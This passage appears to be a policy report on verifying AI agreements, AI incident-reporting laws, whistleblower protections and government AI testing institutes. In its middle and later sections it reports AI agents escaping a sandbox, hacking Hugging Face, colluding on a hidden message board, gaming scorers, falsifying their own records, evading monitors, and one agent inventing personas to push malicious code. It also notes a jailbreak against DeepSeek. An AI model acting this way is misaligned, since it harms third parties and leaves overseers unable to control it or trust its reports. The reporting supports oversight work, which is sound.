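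Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The local company, BC Hydro, located the theft by comparing the power it sent down each line with what customers' meters recorded. Parshall estimates that growers had about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

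A more careful cheat would hide the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States for a 16-chip site. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP completed within two years would need 131 of them. If inspectors visit a randomly chosen fraction f of the possible hosts, the chance that they miss every hidden site is (1 − f)¹³¹. For a 95% chance of finding at least one:

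(1 − f)¹³¹ = 0.05, so f ≈ 2.3%

That is about 5,300 visits over two years. The same calculation gives very different answers for other training runs:

| Size of the hidden training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |

For comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. The figure in the bottom row would rise to about 40,000 if the cheater hid each small site inside a much larger host. All the estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips.

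The table also shows that if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous model by a factor of ten, such a search would require about nine times as many inspections, because the cheat would need fewer sites. That tenfold reduction would take about two years if algorithms improved threefold a year. Parshall assumes that the agreement also restricts research, and so uses a slower rate of 1.5 times a year, at which the reduction would take nearly six years.

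Parshall's method would help a government catch a private company on its own territory. It would be much less useful to the United States for checking China, whose government could falsify the meter readings or supply power from outside the grid. Parshall leaves out both possibilities.

### Which tasks survive a falling threshold

Of the three tasks, finding hidden chips is the most sensitive to the size of a dangerous training run. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the other two more robust, because inspectors can monitor or follow each chip even if a violation needs only a few.

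| Task | Effect of a lower compute threshold | Does it need concentrated production? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips within the rules | More sites and companies to watch; small errors matter more | No |
| Bring new chips under monitoring | Small thefts matter more; secret factories become more feasible | Largely; every new producer must cooperate |
| Find undeclared chips | Becomes impractical as sites start to look ordinary | No, but it is easier if few chips escaped tracking earlier |

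Their confidence about monitored chips depends on a last resort of requiring owners to switch off a data centre if inspectors cannot establish what it is doing. This would work at any threshold, but a country would lose the commercial benefit of its chips. Short of a shutdown, monitoring weakens as algorithms improve. In the example of a site with 100,000 H100s, a tenfold improvement would let the undetected 5.9% do in two days what had taken 20.

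Koopmanschap and Barten's plan for new chips relies on the few companies that make advanced logic dies, packaging and memory. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments would close any factory that refused inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten expect production to stay concentrated for years. But Huawei already supplies more of China's AI compute than Nvidia, so the plan would need Chinese consent from the start. Without it, inspectors at TSMC and the memory makers could track most of the world's new chips but miss many of those that matter most to the agreement.

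Like Pilz and colleagues, Baker and colleagues expect compute controls only to gain time. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences.

### Why chip records have to start early

Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than ones already sold. New chips come from a few factories, while old ones may have had several owners. Smuggled chips are even harder to track because they often lack the sales and payment records that investigators would normally follow.

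Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend concentrating on chips more than on data centres. Distributed training lets many small data centres act as one, but all of them still need chips from somewhere. Inspectors can count the chips they find at any time. To estimate how many they have not found, they also need to know how many the factories made:

undeclared chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips found

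Any error in the production record carries over in full to the estimate of undeclared chips. With about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, a 1% error makes that estimate uncertain by 200,000 chips, and a 5% error by a million. Using public estimates of chip ownership, Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million may be unaccounted for. They use this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, a limit far too high to reassure a rival.

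A better record would lower that limit, but someone has to make it when the chips are produced and installed. A factory can log each chip's identity as it leaves the production line, and an inspector can confirm where the buyer installs it. Ten years later, some buyers will have closed and others will have resold or scrapped their chips. By then, a government that wanted to hide some chips could have produced convincing false paperwork, and the chips, unlike enriched uranium, would leave no physical trace to contradict it.

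A record of chips made while the supply is concentrated would keep much of its value after production spread to more companies. A complete log of the chips that TSMC packaged in 2027 would still put an upper limit on how many of them anyone could be hiding in 2035, even if another company led the market by then. The log would not cover chips from new factories, but the older chips would still be worth tracking because better algorithms would let each of them do more.

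Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. A government that announced plans for an agreement before it had a chip registry would therefore give others a reason to hide chips while they were still untracked.

Like inspections, a registry could help export-control officials, or an enemy looking for targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a registry cannot switch off a chip, so buyers have less to fear from it than from the licensing systems that Ansari expects importing countries to resist.

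### Military sites

Most of these studies examine what is technically possible. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial objections, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after someone found a violation. They also leave out consumer graphics cards, although they expect these to become more useful for training.

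Military sites may be the hardest to inspect. Armed forces may hold large numbers of AI chips, and Barnett expects governments could refuse to let a rival's inspectors near them. The START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks on their nuclear forces, show that hostile governments sometimes accept such inspections. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept them unless they came to see an uncontrolled race as the greater danger.

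Barnett suggests less intrusive checks for these sites, using satellite images, the power supply and chip delivery records. The parties could, for instance, allow each other a fixed number of chips in closed military data centres. Delivery records would help each side judge whether the other had kept to its number, if they went back far enough. They would not show what the exempt chips were computing, so the number would have to be small enough for both sides to accept any use of them.

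## Which reporting rules have survived since 2023

A chip registry or a whistleblower programme works only if someone has a legal duty to report or a legal right to speak. Since 2023 governments have imposed reporting duties on AI developers by executive action and statute. The two main American executive measures lasted fifteen months and four months. The main statutes, from the European Union, California and New York, all survive, although New York's does not take effect until January 2027.

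### Measures that a new president could undo

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence. Developers training models above the order's thresholds had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making the developers' reports quarterly, but had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

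The export framework of January 2025 let close allies buy AI chips freely, limited sales to most other countries, and continued to block sales to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Companies that BIS authorised to run data centres abroad would have had to report on their chips. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to start, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework.

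Neither reversal needed a vote in Congress. But the laws behind the two measures remained. BIS used its export-control powers again for the November 2026 rule, which covers some of the countries the framework would have limited.

### What the statutes require

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also assess the model's risks, secure it and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining these developers in August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

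The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

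Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework. They send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The legislature had passed a stricter version, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

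| Measure | What developers report, and to whom | Trigger | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Training runs, safety tests and clusters, to the Commerce Department | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for biological models; cluster size | None in the order itself | Revoked January 2025 |
| Export framework | Chips at authorised foreign data centres, to BIS | Export or authorisation | Existing export-control penalties | Rescinded May 2025 |
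| EU AI Act | Covered models and serious incidents, to the Commission | 10²⁵ FLOP or designation; incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| SB 53 | Incidents and internal risks, to the Office of Emergency Services | 10²⁶ FLOP; revenue for some duties; incidents | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | Registration and incidents, to a new state office | 10²⁶ FLOP; revenue for some duties; incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027 |

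The fines differ far more than the duties. California could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.01% of that revenue. The EU could fine it up to 3%, or $300 million.

### Whether statutes really last longer

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them through the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on enforcing such laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order cannot repeal a state statute, and both states were still building up enforcement in November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a dedicated team that the attorney general announced that month.

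A federal law could override SB 53. The act also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident rule, so a company would not have to report twice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. Each new state that copies it gives companies another reason to keep the reporting systems they have built, which is the kind of increasing return Pierson described.

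All this fits the prediction that a measure lasts longer when several institutions must agree to end it, but the test is weak because only one of the three statutes, the EU's, has been law for longer than Executive Order 14110 lasted before its revocation. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, so in early December 2026 it is still about two weeks short of the order's lifespan. The RAISE Act has not taken effect.

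The comparison also rests on a single change of administration in Washington. The measures that ended were federal, while the statutes belong to governments that did not go through a similar change. A federal reporting statute might have survived Trump's return, or Congress might have repealed it. SB 53 will see its first change of governor in January 2027, when Gavin Newsom, who signed it, leaves office.

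The chip controls that BIS introduced in October 2022 are a clear counterexample, because they were also executive regulations and they outlived the administration that wrote them. Both parties wanted to restrict China's access to chips, while Trump had campaigned on revoking the AI order. Political support may therefore matter as much as legal form. Statutes may also survive partly because legislators remove the most contested duties before passing them, as happened with New York's fines.

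### Compute, revenue and incidents as triggers

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross it with models that are no longer remarkable, and as algorithms improve, others can build equally dangerous models without reaching it.

The laws differ in how easily officials can correct this. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can adjust its threshold itself, subject to objections from Parliament and member states. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

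A revenue threshold goes out of date much more slowly than a compute threshold. At 3% annual inflation, $500 million loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. Over the same period, threefold annual progress in algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 59,000. Revenue is also easier to check, because companies already record it, whereas regulators may have to rely on a developer's word for its training compute.

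But a revenue threshold works only while the most dangerous models come from companies with large sales. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product would escape it, as would a small company that had distilled a leading model. This could happen even while the chip supply stayed concentrated, because it depends on how many developers there are.

With an incident trigger, legislators don't have to predict which models or companies will be dangerous. However, reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and only if the developer notices. A large company can pay people to read its logs, but a start-up with five employees may never read them. Someone who publishes an open-weight model has no logs from the computers of people who download it.

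California's incident-reporting duty also has the compute problem, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that crossed the threshold and hid an incident would break the law without risking those fines. The California Legislature recognised that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and wrote that more legislation might then be needed. Covering those companies would impose compliance costs that they can less easily afford than large developers can.

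One provision lets members of the public report incidents to the state, so the victim of an attack does not have to wait for the developer to report it. This could help when there are many developers.

### The break-in that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no Californian disclosure rule had required the announcement. Pho (2026) adds in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold.

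The law recognises four types of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters or alters them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

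Nobody was reported hurt at Hugging Face, which leaves the fourth type. That type excludes deception during tests designed to provoke deception, but these agents were taking a hacking test, and some of them worked out how to falsify records of their own actions. A lawyer could argue that this met part of the definition, but whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely is a matter of judgement.

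An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required reports of some incidents that raised the risk of serious harm, even if no harm had occurred yet. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

The public would have learned little even from a compulsory report. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised summaries, but not until 2027. Reports to the EU's AI Office are generally confidential too, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one.

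### What companies volunteered

Most of what the public knows about how the agents behaved comes from OpenAI and investigators it invited. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack.

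Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 7% of the transcripts METR checked contained falsified actions, all on a small scale.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and excluded earlier incidents during training and a later intrusion into its own systems. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

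The investigators relied largely on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

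The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth case from January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed that case on 9 September, after widening its search to 481 million transcripts, and said it had found no others.

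The fourth case exposes a gap in reporting rules like California's. The 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't search its records never has to report. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks the change could also hold back competitors.

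Anthropic gave METR broader terms than OpenAI had. According to Anthropic, the investigation will initially run for eight weeks and include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. These differences show how much an inquiry can depend on what the company allows.

### Holding OpenAI to its own framework

SB 53 has produced at least one useful disclosure. In May 2026 OpenAI published the safety framework that the law requires, in which it promised to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked OpenAI's later releases and found no such tiers. It accuses OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026).

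OpenAI says it is confident it complies. It published evaluations under a separate internal framework, but the Midas Project says these do not assess loss of control. No court has ruled on the allegation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, which would total at most $3 million for three violations.

Requiring companies to publish their promises allowed the watchdog to make its case by comparing public documents, without special access. The disadvantage of this approach is that each company writes its own promises and can change an inconvenient one, provided it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

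### Lawsuits and new proposals

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of public nuisance and of making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

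General state law gave Bonta a way to act on an incident that the specialised law had missed. But his complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. If candid reports become evidence in court, companies may disclose less voluntarily, which would make compulsory reporting more important.

Two days after the suit, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations for broader incident reporting, state-written safety standards and the power to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals, but Newsom has already signed two related California laws, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a register of AI auditors.

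Federal officials also relied on older powers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law. A subpoena can compel a company to produce documents, but unlike a reporting duty, it depends on officials already suspecting that something is wrong.

### Whistleblowers and the dismissals at OpenAI

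Employees may know about an incident that their company has not noticed or reported. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

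These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who came across a danger while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking and so may not cover conduct that is dangerous but legal.

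Protection under SB 53 also depends on who receives the disclosure. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with authority to investigate the problem, but it does not list journalists or outside evaluators.

That omission became more important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

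The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. Even if Korbak's account is right, SB 53 might not help him, because METR is not among the recipients the law lists. He would have a stronger claim if he had raised the same concerns with a manager and could show that this contributed to his dismissal. Lawmakers could extend protection to disclosures made to approved outside investigators, with rules for handling trade secrets and security details.

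## What government AI institutes have built and how secure they are

An incident report helps a government only if it has staff who can judge whether the developer's account is plausible, repeat the important tests and work out which other models might behave the same way. Since 2023 Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body with such staff. Supporters of these bodies argue that this expertise should outlast any particular rule.

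Engineers who test whether models can break into computer networks can use the same skills under a voluntary agreement this year, a reporting law next year and perhaps a treaty later. Those skills apply regardless of who made the chips that trained a model, and testers, like data-centre inspectors, could become more valuable as the chip supply spreads. But an expert body needs money, access to models and people willing to work for public pay, and a government can lose any of these without losing control of any chips.

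### Britain, the United States and the EU compared

The American institute has had three names in three years. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump decided in September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). An Associated Press investigation puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, which implies a British budget of about $80 million (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

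The funding gap between the British institute and the American centre is about to widen. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The extra money would fund the American centre for 16 years.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
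| Legal position | Research organisation inside a government department | Part of the Commerce Department | Part of the European Commission, with duties under the AI Act |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Very small, with recent departures | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not testers |
| Money | About $80 million a year, plus the new £120 million | $10 million a year | A share of the Commission's budget |
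| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand information and evaluate models |
| Published work | Test results, research and software tools | Test results until 2026; draft guidance since | Guidelines and a code of practice |

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position because the AI Act requires the Commission to develop expertise through it, and removing that duty would take new legislation. The office has published far less than the British institute about what particular models can do, though the British institute has no power to make companies cooperate.

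### New names in 2025 and after

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 a Labour minister, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it towards national security and crime, as ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) records. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, but it continued to test cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on research into more than 30 leading systems over two years.

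The US Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency, days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and gave it part of the work the order required. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new tasks, including assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

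The centre nevertheless kept testing. In September 2025 it reported that a common trick for getting round safeguards made DeepSeek's most secure model comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The centre is still operating nearly two years after the executive order ended, which is the best evidence that expertise can survive the loss of the rule it was meant to support.

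The centre still exists, but it publishes less than it did. The Associated Press reports that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. It has stopped publishing its assessments of how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Work on standards seems more robust. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments in November on draft guidance from the centre. ("Uplift" is how much more a person can do with a model's help.) Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST also launched a platform in July that grades models using exclusive data.

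The voluntary safety pact that Trump announced in September gave the centre's staff a chance to support a new rule. Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply, so the government may keep its experts without using them.

### What the British testers found

When AI agents carry out long tasks, developers often use a second model as a monitor. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how this kind of oversight might weaken. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its pre-release tests of new models.

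*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to the accompanying summary, models are solving more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes also evaded a monitor more often when it could see only their actions.

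These tests measure how well monitoring works under set conditions, so they can't show how many real incidents developers have missed. They still matter for laws like California's, under which developers report only the incidents they discover, because a developer with a weaker monitor will discover fewer. Each company knows its own models best, but the institute has no product to sell and can compare models from competing companies.

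The institute also caused an incident of its own. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with seven models. To see the most the models could do, they gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

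Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. It tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

Some tasks contained mistakes that made them look impossible to complete within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without such mistakes. Nobody was monitoring the exercise live. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough.

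The AI Security Institute published its account eight days after the discovery, named both companies' models and described its own mistakes. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that most testing could resume after changes made with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) draws on its experience to set out practices that the institute wants to develop with companies and that could later inform formal technical standards. The institute has also released some of its testing software for anyone to use and signed cooperation agreements with Germany and Australia, according to its list of work for 2026. If a future British government closed the institute, other countries could keep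 using the software, though they would have to find people to maintain it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment and the cuts of 2025

The United States has closed a respected expert body before. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the office, which produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own, ended OTA's funding. The office cost about $22 million a year, more than twice CAISI's current budget even before adjusting for inflation.

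Congress closed the OTA by cutting off its funding and never repealed the law that created it. A statute therefore protects an expert body less well than it protects a reporting duty, because the body needs continued funding, while companies must obey the duty until the law changes. The OTA's reports are still available online, but its analysts found other jobs. Congress's audit office began assessing technologies on a small scale in 2002 and did not set up a large science and technology team until 2019.

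The OTA lacked several features that should help an institution survive. Its only client was Congress, no company or agency had built its own procedures around the office's work, and few voters would notice its absence. Today's AI institutes are somewhat better placed. Companies use their test results, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. The British institute has kept its funding through a change of governing party and, in 2026, a change of prime minister. Unlike the OTA, however, it has not faced incoming leaders who wanted to close it.

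An administration can lose technical staff without closing an institution, as recent American cuts show. By 2024 the Biden administration's recruitment drive had brought more than 200 AI specialists into federal agencies. Many were still on probation, with little job protection, when the Trump administration began dismissing probationary employees across the government in February 2025. The following month it closed 18F, a team that built software for other agencies. A government that hires quickly in a new field will have many specialists in their first year or two, when they are especially easy to dismiss.

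Ordinary turnover can do similar damage. Suppose an institute has 100 testers and a quarter of them leave each year. If it stops hiring, the number left after n years is 100 × 0.75ⁿ:

after 2 years: 56

after 4 years: 32

Half would be gone in about two years and five months. The 20-year half-life assumed earlier for a trained inspectorate is plausible only if the inspectorate keeps replacing the people it loses, so the government has to renew that expertise every year.

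### Access, pay and skills that go out of date

Critics point out that companies decide what the testers see. Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* notes that the British institute gets models under voluntary agreements. A company that disliked the institute's findings could therefore stop sharing its models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from testers they choose. The British institute's tests are an exception, but they also depend on the companies' consent.

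Companies have reasons to cooperate. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and their work can expose flaws before criminals find them. After the July incident, an OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that independent testing was "essential" (*AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack*, 2026). But that statement doesn't bind the company, so the EU's legal powers are a better guarantee of cooperation.

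The spread of open-weight models will solve part of the access problem. The American centre could test DeepSeek's models without the company's permission. If open models stay as close behind the best closed ones as they are now, testers will be able to examine something near the frontier. They will still need permission to examine the newest systems. The British institute also warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model, so an agreement that covers only finished models would miss them.

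Pay is a harder problem, because leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several times what governments do. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, and the standard US federal pay scale topped out just below $200,000. The British institute has still hired more than 100 technical staff, which suggests that early access to models and a public purpose attract some people for a while. When staff leave for industry, the institute loses their knowledge, but companies gain people who know what government testers will ask.

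Testers' skills also go out of date, as the institute's misplaced confidence in open internet access showed. Keeping up means working on each new generation of models, which is becoming expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is. A body with an eighth of the British budget might therefore reach falsely reassuring conclusions because it could not afford longer tests.

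### Ties to companies and to politicians

The people best able to test advanced models have often helped to build them. The AI Security Institute says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Such people may sympathise with former colleagues or hope to return to industry, and an institute that depends on AI companies for voluntary access has a further reason not to offend them.

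The incident report is some evidence against capture, since it embarrassed two companies whose cooperation the institute needs. But it also embarrassed the institute, and one candid report can't show what testers leave out of others. Hiring from outside the AI companies also helps prevent capture. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, for example, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

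In Washington the more immediate worry is political control. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff at the American centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a larger budget would not help the public if the results stayed secret. Congress noticed when the centre stopped publishing results because the centre had published them before. A legal duty to publish on a fixed schedule would give lawmakers and courts grounds to demand the results.

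## What scientific assessments and unofficial dialogues have achieved

A government testing institute can tell its own ministers what a model can do, but a rival government has little reason to believe it. Shared scientific assessments and track-two dialogues might give both governments information they can trust. In a shared assessment, experts from many countries review the evidence and write down what they agree on. In a track-two dialogue, experts who do not formally represent their governments meet, usually in private, and take what they learn home.

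Scientific assessments and unofficial dialogues can both give negotiators a common set of facts. Dialogues can also keep people in contact when official talks stop, and prepare texts that governments adopt later. Neither depends on control of the chip supply, so both should remain useful when that supply becomes less concentrated. It is less clear whether they change what governments do.

### Pugwash, the test ban and missile defence

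The best-known precedent began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a Canadian village. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting, but the organisers later limited his role because they wanted the conferences to draw their authority from science. Participants came as individuals and mostly spoke off the record, but they could pass information to the highest levels of government, according to Rethinking Security (2025).

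In 1962 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on how to detect underground ones. British Pugwash (2025) recounts that scientists from the two countries, at a Pugwash meeting that year, worked out a "black box" system of sealed instruments that would record tremors on each country's territory without foreign staff. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three such stations. But he would allow only two or three inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least eight.

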